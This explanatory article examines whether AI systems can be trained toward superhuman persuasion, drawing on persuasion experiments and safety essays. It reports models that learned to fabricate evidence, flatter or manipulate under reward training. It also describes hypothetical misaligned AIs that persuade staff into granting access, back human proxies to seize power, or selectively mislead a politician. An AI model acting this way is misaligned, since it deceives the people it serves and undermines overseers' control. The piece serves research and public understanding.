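# Whether AI can train itself to superhuman persuasion, and how much depends on the listener

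## What persuasion, manipulation and "superhuman" mean here

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, want or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Companies build them into chatbots. Advertisers, canvassers and propagandists also persuade people for a living, but a chatbot can reply to people, unlike a leaflet, and one system can hold many conversations at once at little cost. Its developers can also record which replies changed people's minds and train the next version on that record.

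Researchers and developers disagree about where such training leads. According to the optimisation argument, a system repeatedly trained on whatever moves people will get better at moving them by any means that works, including manipulation, until people cannot reliably resist it. According to the listener argument, people change their minds only when they choose to engage and find what they hear convincing, so even the most skilled persuader has little power over someone who will not listen.

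Some of this dispute arises because "persuasion", "superhuman" and "self-improvement" each have several meanings, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one meaning for a finding about another.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The output is manipulative if it is likely to do so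 by misrepresenting information, or by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

Manipulation in this sense does not require a lie. Someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour may say nothing false. The definition also does not depend on whether the result is good. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example in which one person gives another good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to it. This is rational persuasion with a bad outcome. Manipulation can also have a good outcome, as when an invented statistic leads a smoker to quit. Neither definition depends on what the machine intends, so both can be used even though philosophers disagree about whether language models intend anything.

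*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) adds a test based on the listener's experience, taken from earlier work by Daniel Susser and co-authors. People who have been rationally persuaded understand how and why their belief changed, and they stand by it. People who have been manipulated may not notice, but if they do, they feel played and cannot make sense of their own motives.

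Many cases fall in between. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new bus lane by listing eight true, relevant facts and leaving out three that count against it. The list gives a false picture of the evidence, and the listener could check every fact on it without learning what is missing. Jones and Bergen name the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line. Much depends on what the listener knows about the speaker. People expect a campaigner to give one side of the story, and they discount for it. If they take the chatbot for a neutral adviser, they do not discount, so the list works partly because they have misjudged its source. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited uses of AI also emphasise this. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises them, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it has to explain the system's objectives and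 how it functions.

Whether "persuasion" covers manipulation partly depends on the writer's purpose. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. This narrow sense suits moral and legal questions because it reserves a word for acceptable influence. Jones and Bergen prefer a wide sense that includes manipulation, because a person or model told to change someone's opinion will probably mix fair and unfair means, and researchers need a word for the mixture. El-Sayed and colleagues, who also use the wide sense, give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

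The wide sense of "persuasion" is the right one for interpreting experiments, because a change of attitude looks the same on a questionnaire however it came about. A large measured effect is therefore not in itself evidence of manipulation or of good arguments.

### Two meanings of "superhuman"

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used "superhuman" in two different ways. One appears in its *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025. OpenAI took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Human raters then scored how persuasive replies from models and people were. The models scored between the 80th and 90th percentile, meaning that a randomly chosen model reply had an 80 to 90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for results far above the 95th percentile.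 In this sense, superhuman means better than people at the same task, as a chess program is. The stricter form, expert-surpassing persuasion, means having a larger average effect than the best human persuaders.

Just over a year earlier, OpenAI had meant something far stronger by "superhuman". Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for catastrophic risks, set out four levels of persuasive ability. A "medium" model matched typical human-written content, and a "high" one matched a person capable of changing opinion across a whole country. A "critical" model, the top level, could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their natural interest. This level describes overpowering persuasion, and OpenAI called it "a superhuman persuasive threat". The April 2025 version has no threshold for persuasion, because the company decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria for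 severe harm.

The best evidence that AI can persuade better than experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with elite debaters, professional canvassers and others in typed conversations, most of them about British policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. Among listeners who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. (These are raw shares, with no control group subtracted.) This is still far from overpowering persuasion, because more than half of the AI's initial opponents did not come to support its position, and supporting a policy on a questionnaire had no consequences for them.

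You can't tell from a ranking of persuaders how far listeners can be moved. Suppose the best human moves people 8 points and an AI moves them 13. The ranking would be the same whether the most any persuader could achieve was 15 points or 80. If the debaters had won, that would have been evidence against overpowering persuasion, because a system that can bring almost anyone to almost anything should beat a debater. Their loss only removes that objection. Evidence for overpowering persuasion would have to be something else, such as an AI persuading nearly all listeners who have strong reasons to refuse.

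None of this makes expert-surpassing persuasion harmless. A few points can decide a close election.

### Three things called self-improvement

An AI that "trains itself to persuade" might be doing any of three things, which differ in who makes the decisions and what makes the AI more persuasive.

The simplest form of self-training is repeated training on persuasive success. Developers let a model try to persuade people, measure which replies worked, adjust it to produce more like them, and repeat. Jones and Bergen suggest that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes this plausible. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go better than they can, and a model might similarly find arguments that persuade for reasons its developers don't understand. Humans still choose the goal, the audience and the measure of success. They could base the reward on clicks, on whether users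 end up agreeing, or on the verdicts of other language models that stand in for listeners.

A system that designs its own next round would make those choices itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "AI self-improvement" as the ability of a system to accelerate AI research, including research that raises its own capability. The highest threshold is fully automated research. One sign of it would be a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The definition does not mention persuasion. To use this ability to build a better persuader, the system would have to take up persuasion as a task, find or simulate listeners, and judge what had worked.

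Persuasiveness can also rise as a by-product of general ability. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected arguments of about 250 words on 28 topics from human writers and three generations of Claude. It asked people how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading one of the arguments. Within each size class, every generation was more persuasive than the last. The difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model of that time, and the human writers was not statistically significant. Anthropic interpreted the results as a general trend for larger and more capable models to be more persuasive.

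The difference between these processes matters in practice. A developer who stops training for persuasion is no longer rewarding models for it, but still gets the persuasiveness that arises as a by-product. Anthropic recorded a series of increasingly persuasive models, but this does not show that any of them learned from its own successes.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used the standard design. Listeners first rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. Afterwards, listeners rated the same proposal again. Because assignment was random, the groups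 were alike on average at the start, so the conversations caused the differences that appeared between them afterwards.

Here are invented results for 300 listeners, 100 in each group.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (neutral chat) | 42 | 44 | none, by definition |
| Human expert | 42 | 51 | 51 − 44 = 7 |
| AI | 42 | 55 | 55 − 44 = 11 |

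Ratings rose by 13 points among the AI's listeners, but the AI's persuasive effect is 11 points, because ratings in the control group rose by 2 without any argument. People do not answer a question exactly the same way twice. The AI's advantage over the expert is 55 − 51 = 4 points, and it helps to check which of these two figures a headline reports. In real data the groups' average first ratings differ slightly, so researchers adjust for them. They also report a 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. For the 4.6-point advantage over elite debaters, it ran from 3.1 to 6.1. An interval that included zero would have left open whether the AI had any advantage.

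Simon likens a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it. That is a fair picture of the average shift, but it may not describe any actual listener. An average effect of 11 points could mean that each of 100 people moved by 11 points, or that 22 of them moved by 50 and the other 78 didn't move at all. The second result would be much more worrying for those 22.

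A control group does not remove every distortion. Anthropic warned that some participants may report a bigger change than they feel, because they think the researchers want one.

Ratings also don't measure behaviour. Someone who moves from 42 to 55 on a tax proposal has not voted, paid or signed anything, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated. They therefore ran a further experiment that measured how much of a £1 bonus listeners gave to charity. The second rating also comes only minutes after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. When the same researchers went back to listeners from the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

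Hackenburg and colleagues recruited listeners through Prolific, a website where people complete studies for pay, at about £12 an hour, and excluded anyone who dropped out before the conversation or failed an engagement check. This is a sensible way to measure how a conversation affects people who have it, but it takes for granted that people will listen, which is what the listener argument is about. Simon thinks winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. If, for example, only one person in twenty outside the laboratory would talk to the AI in the table, its 11 points would average out at about half a point across everyone it approached. Researchers can't learn whether one in twenty is the right figure from an experiment that pays people to listen.

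## The argument that repeated optimisation leads to manipulation

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have strange results. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) quotes this alongside an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AI would overcome many people at the first attempt, possibly including Musk himself. Neither man gave a reason or said what he meant by "superhuman". Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of a podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

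Much of the reasoning behind such forecasts appears in two essays from before ChatGPT existed. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The other is *Risks from AI persuasion*, by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. Neither sets the argument out as a list of premises, but with later writings they support this version:

1. Even the best human persuaders fall far short of what is possible.
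2. Developers can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, and train a model on the result.
3. This training rewards whatever works, whether or not it is true or fair.
4. One system can hold millions of conversations and pool what it learns from them.
5. Listeners can't reliably tell when a system is manipulating them.

The conclusion is that a system which goes through enough rounds of this training will manipulate people in ways they cannot reliably resist.

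### Why persuasion might be easy to train

Kokotajlo guesses that persuasion can improve well beyond human skill. He thinks some strategies work only in one exact version and on one kind of listener, and that no human has the data or the time to find that version. He imagines a tool that has learned from past conversations how to fluster a certain kind of person by challenging their prejudice against machine consciousness. In his example, if the tool then expresses sympathy and changes the subject, half of these people go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise.

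Those numbers are invented, and whether such recipes exist is the point in dispute. Some games leave little room for improvement. At noughts and crosses, the best computer can only draw against a careful ten-year-old, whereas at chess, computers became much better than the human champion. People who make the listener argument think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses. Barnes gives one reason to agree with them: our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate us.

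Barnes is more confident that persuasion suits machine learning. A company could pay people to chat with a model and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. The model would also get feedback quickly. Even if developers waited several days before asking for opinions, Barnes argues, learning to persuade would be much easier than learning to act in the world over days or years. This may explain the order in Altman's forecast, since an AI could learn to persuade someone in a short conversation long before it could run a company. A commenter on a later post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, guessed that superhuman mathematics and programming would come first, because answers there are easier to verify and evolution has already strongly selected humans for persuasion.

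Barnes accepts that ratings taken just after a conversation may not reflect lasting beliefs or behaviour. Developers can run follow-up surveys, but these make each example slower and more expensive to collect.

A model rewarded for agreement gains as much from a flattering answer as from a good explanation that produces the same agreement. Barnes points out that this can happen even when no one wants a persuasive model. A company that trains a model on naive customer feedback will tend to get one that tells customers what they want to hear and doesn't correct their misconceptions. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes a similar commercial incentive. Companies have good reason to stop their systems from stating obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but less reason to stop plausible ones that users are unlikely to catch.

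Rewarding an AI for whatever persuades people also rewards it for telling the truth when the truth is most persuasive. Training will favour manipulation only if it persuades the people who supply the feedback better than honest argument does. If those people check what they are told, manipulation may well be less effective.

The claim about scale is easier to accept. Burtell and Woodside compare an AI that drafts many replies and picks the most persuasive to a politician with a team of speechwriters. The AI also doesn't get tired and can talk for as long as the listener likes. In their example, a doctor who wants a patient to exercise more may not see that patient again for months, while an AI could check in as often as was useful and adjust its approach based on what had worked with all its other patients. Kokotajlo similarly contrasts AI with past propagandists, who had to learn from late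 and unreliable signals. Barnes thinks human persuaders mainly lack time. Political canvassing seems to have small effects, and friends and partners probably have much larger ones. No campaign can give every voter a persuader that close to them, but a company with a popular chatbot might nearly do so. The company would still have to collect the conversations and work out which ones had succeeded, because a model doesn't learn just from talking to millions of people.

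### What each sense of "superhuman" requires

An AI could out-persuade every human expert without manipulating anyone. It would only need the best humans to be somewhat less persuasive than is possible, and to surpass them through training or general ability. Everything it said could be true, and its listeners could know exactly what it was doing. Surpassing human experts therefore doesn't require training that favours falsehood, or listeners who fail to notice manipulation.

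Overpowering persuasion requires much more. The model has to be vastly more persuasive than humans. Developers have to measure lasting beliefs and costly actions, because a model trained on questionnaire ratings learns to raise those ratings. Training has to reward manipulation more than honesty, since good reasons seldom lead people to act against their own interests. And listeners have to miss what is happening, or be unable to walk away when they notice. Only the need for millions of real conversations can be avoided. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that a system able to simulate a listener accurately could rehearse arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked.

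Barnes's own tests fall between these two senses. For "highly competent persuasion", a person talks to an AI for as long as they want, after being warned that it may lie, manipulate them and show them fake videos. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person trusts it more than any other source for the next few days. She also describes two milder abilities. A companion bot forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and comes to influence them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. An assistant bot is very reliable on everyday matters that its user can check, so the user also believes it on matters they can't check and lets it choose their news.

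Barnes estimated that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, the warned-listener test had a 15% chance, and each of the bots a 30% chance, of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called these numbers "very made-up". Her explanation of how such influence could last is more useful. A persuader doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently if it can become a source they trust and bring them back before the effect wears off. If she is right, the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found months after a single conversation is less reassuring for someone who talks to the same chatbot every day.

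The other early authors also stop short of the full conclusion. Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. He gives a 5% chance that this problem will matter more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also argues that small gains can matter. If each person who receives a message passes it on 10% more often, by the tenth round of sharing it reaches about 2.6 times as many people as it otherwise would.

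Burtell and Woodside argue that humans could lose control of their own future if AI systems became more persuasive than, say, 99% of people. Most of society's persuasive power might then belong to machines, and people's beliefs would come to depend on the few who run the machines, or on whatever the machines have an incentive to promote. People might end up with beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable as customers. The 99% bar is lower than it sounds, since half a million people meet it in a country with 50 million adults. Those people don't take control of the country's future because they want different things and get in each other's way. So the danger they describe comes mostly from one system, or a few similar ones, talking to everybody, and it would be much smaller if many competing systems pushed in different directions.

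### Combining the skills of every persuader

Some people who expect overpowering persuasion also argue that a system could persuade more people than any human can. No single human can persuade everyone, they say, but almost everyone is open to somebody, whether a preacher, a salesman or a demagogue. A system with all of these people's skills would then persuade most of the population, even if it was no better at any one skill than the relevant human.

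Suppose that five human persuaders can each win over a different 20% of a population. A system that could match all five, and correctly choose which one to imitate for each listener, would win over everyone. But if all five persuade the same suggestible 20%, the system would do no better than any one of them. The argument works only to the extent that different persuaders succeed with different people.

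The skills also have to combine. A speaker who was both a stern preacher and a flippant friend would seem odd, but an AI in private conversations could be the preacher to one listener and the friend to another. It's harder to see how it would copy a mass leader, whose followers also persuade each other. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a post that grades possible persuaders from worse than human up to total control of behaviour, points out that famous leaders depended on their situation and on having "a poster on every street corner". Steve Jobs was brilliant at selling computers and phones but had no great effect on anything else. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian imperial couple, who believed he could heal their son, but others saw what was happening and murdered him.

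The same post questions how much an AI would gain by tailoring its approach to each individual, since people may be similar enough that about 100 profiles would provide most of the benefit. If so, the combined persuader would be easier to build, because it would need only about 100 styles. It would also have less of an advantage over advertisers and campaigns, who already divide their audiences into groups.

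Someone who can be persuaded by another human can't necessarily be persuaded by an AI. A son sends flowers on Mother's Day partly because his mother will be sad if he doesn't, but if a chatbot nags him about it, he can close the laptop. A car salesman can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer money. Burtell and Woodside add that an AI has no body language and no first-hand experience, such as having tasted the food at a restaurant it reviews. An AI could pretend to be a person who has these things, as long as the listener couldn't check. It could also earn people's trust by giving them something else they want, such as excellent advice, which is how Barnes's assistant bot gets its influence.

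The largest gap in the argument concerns what people are open to. A woman who joins a church after months of talking to a preacher might still refuse to give the same preacher her savings. Perhaps everyone has some belief that some persuader could change, but it doesn't follow that one system could bring everyone to any belief. Overpowering persuasion means being able to do almost exactly that. The combination argument is a fair reason to expect an AI to persuade more kinds of people than any one human can. *Levels of superpersuasion* reaches a similar limit, saying that anything stronger than history's most charismatic leaders, copied many times and tailored to each listener, would be surprising.

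### Why a few people might be enough

A persuader that fails with nearly everyone could still do great harm if the few people it persuades have the right jobs. One engineer might be able to copy a model out of a company's computers, and one official might be able to connect it to a military network. Tadepalli describes the same worry, that an AI which can't yet do much by itself might talk people into doing things for it.

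Suppose that 200 employees could each give an AI the access it wants, and that it has a 1% chance of persuading each of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so even a very weak persuader would probably succeed. But about 198 people would refuse, and if only one in twenty of them noticed and reported the attempt, the company would receive about ten reports. Whether listeners can detect manipulation therefore matters more in this case than how skilled the persuader is. The number of suitable targets also matters, because an AI that needs one particular person can't make up for a low success rate by trying 200 people.

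With so few targets, an AI might also use bribes or threats. A commenter on the post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* considered bribery and blackmail the most effective methods. Blackmail is coercion, which El-Sayed and colleagues exclude from persuasion. People who count blackmail as "superpersuasion" will find superpersuasion more plausible than people who are thinking only of talk.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* extends the argument to political power. It responds to a friend of the author who believes in something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice new tricks and push back before anyone gets too far ahead. The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte got very far ahead with human abilities, so an AI could do the same by helping a human proxy take over a country. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail, but argues that an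 AI could back many proxies at once and drop the ones who made no progress. The post names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they helped create. An AI that won one of them over could put spyware into the code its models write for other companies, and could reach almost a billion people through its chat interface.

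Dictators show that a human can take over a country partly by persuading others. They are poor evidence that anyone could plan it reliably, because we remember only the few who succeeded. Backing many proxies helps less than it seems, since proxies who want the same office will fight each other, and each could expose the plan. A commenter on the post suggests that if persuasive AI were available to everyone, more people would compete for power, and power might end up more evenly spread. That depends on whether everyone gets equally good systems.

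A 2026 post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a less conspicuous route to manipulation. It assumes AIs that outperform humans at all remote work and are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. In its example, one of these AIs wants a politician to believe that a long-serving adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI has given excellent advice for months, and the one time the politician ignored it, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI mentions its suspicions about the adviser. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent a lot. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents add to the suspicion, and AI produced or amplified much of this material. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favour, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

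This politician isn't gullible for trusting the AI, since doing so has paid off and rivals who double-check everything will move more slowly. The author therefore thinks a salesman is the wrong picture of AI persuasion. The author doesn't claim that such an AI could convince people of something like 1 + 1 = 3, and thinks it would probably only need to convince them of things slightly outside what they would normally accept. AI is already gaining the necessary access. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

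The AI in this story needs no special training in persuasion, because its influence comes from being useful. But the story works only if the politician's sources are far less independent than they look. A chief of staff who had actually spoken to the adviser could spoil the plan, as could a second AI with different aims. The author accepts that competing AIs might expose each other's lies, but warns that they might also collude, or never be in a position to catch the lie.

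## How systems are trained to persuade, and where the loop stalls

The optimisation argument depends on a loop in which developers repeatedly train a model on its persuasive successes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the fullest published account of a single round. It reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which British adults discussed politics with a language model. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

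### One round of training

A round starts with conversations whose results are known. The first experiment supplied these, with listeners' ratings from before and after each chat.

The simplest way to use these records is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the conversations that worked. But some listeners are easier to persuade than others, so a successful conversation doesn't always reflect the persuader's skill. To account for this, the researchers predicted each listener's final rating from their first rating, age, politics and other details. They kept the quarter of conversations whose final ratings exceeded the predictions by the most, which gave them about 9,300 training examples.

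They also built a reward model from 56,283 conversations. They trained a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to predict after every turn how persuasive the whole conversation would be, using only the conversation up to that point. To keep it from fitting quirks of the data, they also trained it to predict the listener's next message and the listener's rating of the conversation.

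The reward model then chose replies for new listeners. Suppose a listener objects that a carbon tax would hurt pensioners. The persuader drafts 12 replies, perhaps one about rebates and another about heating costs, and the reward model scores each one. The listener sees only the highest-scoring reply. In the third experiment, the persuader drafted 20 replies each time.

This method leaves the persuader unchanged. With reinforcement learning, developers would adjust the persuader to make it more likely to write high-scoring replies. Either way, they then test the result on new listeners, and they can train the next reward model on those conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues didn't do this retraining, so their third experiment still used a reward model trained on conversations from the first.

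### What made the models more persuasive

The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on the 100-point scale, next to the persuasive effect without it.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open Llama models | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
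| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

In this study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. The 51% is a best case, and on average the reward model added about a third to the persuasive effect of the open models and only about 6% to that of the commercial ones. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. The method still matters for anyone without a large budget, because a small Llama model with the reward model persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

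The researchers had no part in the largest difference due to post-training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved listeners 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so the result doesn't show whether the extra persuasiveness was intended or a by-product of something else.

Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Among the commercial models alone, the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because their developers train them so differently. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, published in *PNAS* in 2025, found diminishing returns to model size for single political messages. Size may matter more in conversation than in a single message. However, the models tested in conversation date from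 May 2025 or before, and the trend may not hold for later ones.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, and no version of it added more than a point. The models received the listener's first rating and their reasons for it, and in some conditions their age, sex, education and party as well. This counts against the idea that an AI will find the one appeal that works on each individual, which depends on people differing a lot in what persuades them. A better-trained system might find differences that these models missed, but so far there is little sign of them.

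The most successful of the eight prompts told the model to lead with facts and evidence that the listener was unlikely to know. Telling the model to connect the policy to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own views at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could, although human campaigners favour both techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues later used the facts-and-evidence prompt when they set AI systems against elite debaters.

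### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 fact-checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

Claim density explains less of the reward model's success. For the open models, the reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The other two points probably came from which claims the reward model scored highly, or from an unmeasured feature of the replies.

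A version of GPT-4o with web access then scored each claim for accuracy, and on a sample its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the open models, the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised it by about 5 points but didn't make them detectably more persuasive.

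The false claims look more like a side effect of producing many claims than a reason the models persuaded people. Across the other conditions, false claims had no extra persuasive effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

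Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that a persuader combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information would move listeners 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. These effects are large for conversations that averaged nine minutes. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

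### Training on approval and on belief

Several results from 2024 and 2025 support Barnes's warning about training on users' approval. Williams and co-authors found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate susceptible users. Wen and co-authors found that training on human feedback could make models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. El and Zou trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and the models became more deceptive as they became more successful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. Part of its training had rewarded replies that users marked with a thumbs-up.

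*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a language model directly for changing another model's belief. It used criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence. The other played a juror and stated the probability that it would convict after each of the prosecutor's three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could tell when the prosecutor invented some.

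In the harder version of the game, the juror began with a 10% probability of conviction, so a prosecutor could raise it by at most 90 percentage points. Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised it by 49 points and the larger by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, though nobody had told the models to lie. The models also fabricated more when the researchers moved them to new tasks, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

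Wei and colleagues compared 42 strategies across 8,800 games. Logical argument was among those most strongly associated with conviction, along with misrepresentation, coercive language and false information. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could strengthen whichever was easiest to find.

Some of the fabrications were not lies in the ordinary sense, because the prosecutor models did not recognise them as false. The researchers showed the models claims the models had fabricated and asked whether each one was true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their fabrications, even though the fabrications became more blatant. The researchers then trained the models to detect fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but they still used about as many manipulative strategies as before.

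Other remedies worked better. Definitions of forbidden strategies and examples of honest persuasion helped at first, but much of the benefit wore off as training continued. Sometimes a model listed a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning and used it in its speech anyway. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden strategy cut their number by more than half, but it also limited how persuasive the prosecutor became. The prosecutor's effect on the juror grew by only about 27% with the penalty. Without it, the effect had grown by about 75% in the smaller model and had more than doubled in the larger one.

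It isn't clear how much of this carries over to people. One phrase that spread during training was "I urge you to update your belief". A human juror has little reason to change their mind when they hear that, so the training may have found a weakness in the model that played the juror. Fabrication was associated with success against this juror, but in the British experiments instructions to lie produced no measurable gain. Wei and colleagues showed that training can favour manipulation when a language model supplies the feedback, but nobody has yet shown this for human listeners over repeated training.

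### How much a round gains

A short calculation shows why choosing between replies brings modest gains. Suppose that the replies a persuader might write at some point in a conversation differ in their true effect, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 2 points. Suppose also that the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those true effects, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Both numbers are assumptions. The expected gain is then

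gain = (how far the best of *k* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations) × 0.3 × 2 points.

| Drafts to choose from (*k*) | Best draw above average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.4 |

Going from 4 drafts to 64 takes sixteen times as much computation and adds only 0.8 points. Every figure in the last column would double if the correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.6, or if the persuader's drafts varied twice as much. The effect of variation fits the small gains in commercial models, if their drafts really are more alike. The calculation covers a single choice among drafts, but a conversation involves several, and their gains may add up or overlap.

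To improve the reward model, developers need more data from listeners, and people are a noisy source. Suppose that listeners' final ratings, after allowing for their first ones, have a standard deviation of 20 points. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new version is better than the old one, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of listeners needed for each version is

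*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ gain².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a 5-point gain, *n* is about 250. For a 1-point gain, it is about 6,300, because a gain one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many people. The assumed 20 points may be slightly too high. The uncertainty that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report implies a figure nearer 15, which would reduce 6,300 to about 3,500.

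A large company could easily afford the listeners at this stage. If each earns £3 for a quarter of an hour, 12,600 listeners cost about £38,000. Testing becomes expensive later, as the gains shrink, because confirming a gain of a tenth of a point would take about 630,000 listeners per version.

A chess program can train by playing millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, at no cost beyond the electricity. Because its opponent improves at the same rate, the program always has something new to learn. In persuasion, no rule determines whether a reply worked. Somebody has to read it and report what they think, and their answer depends on their mood and how they interpret the question. The same person can't judge the next version afresh, because they have already heard the arguments.

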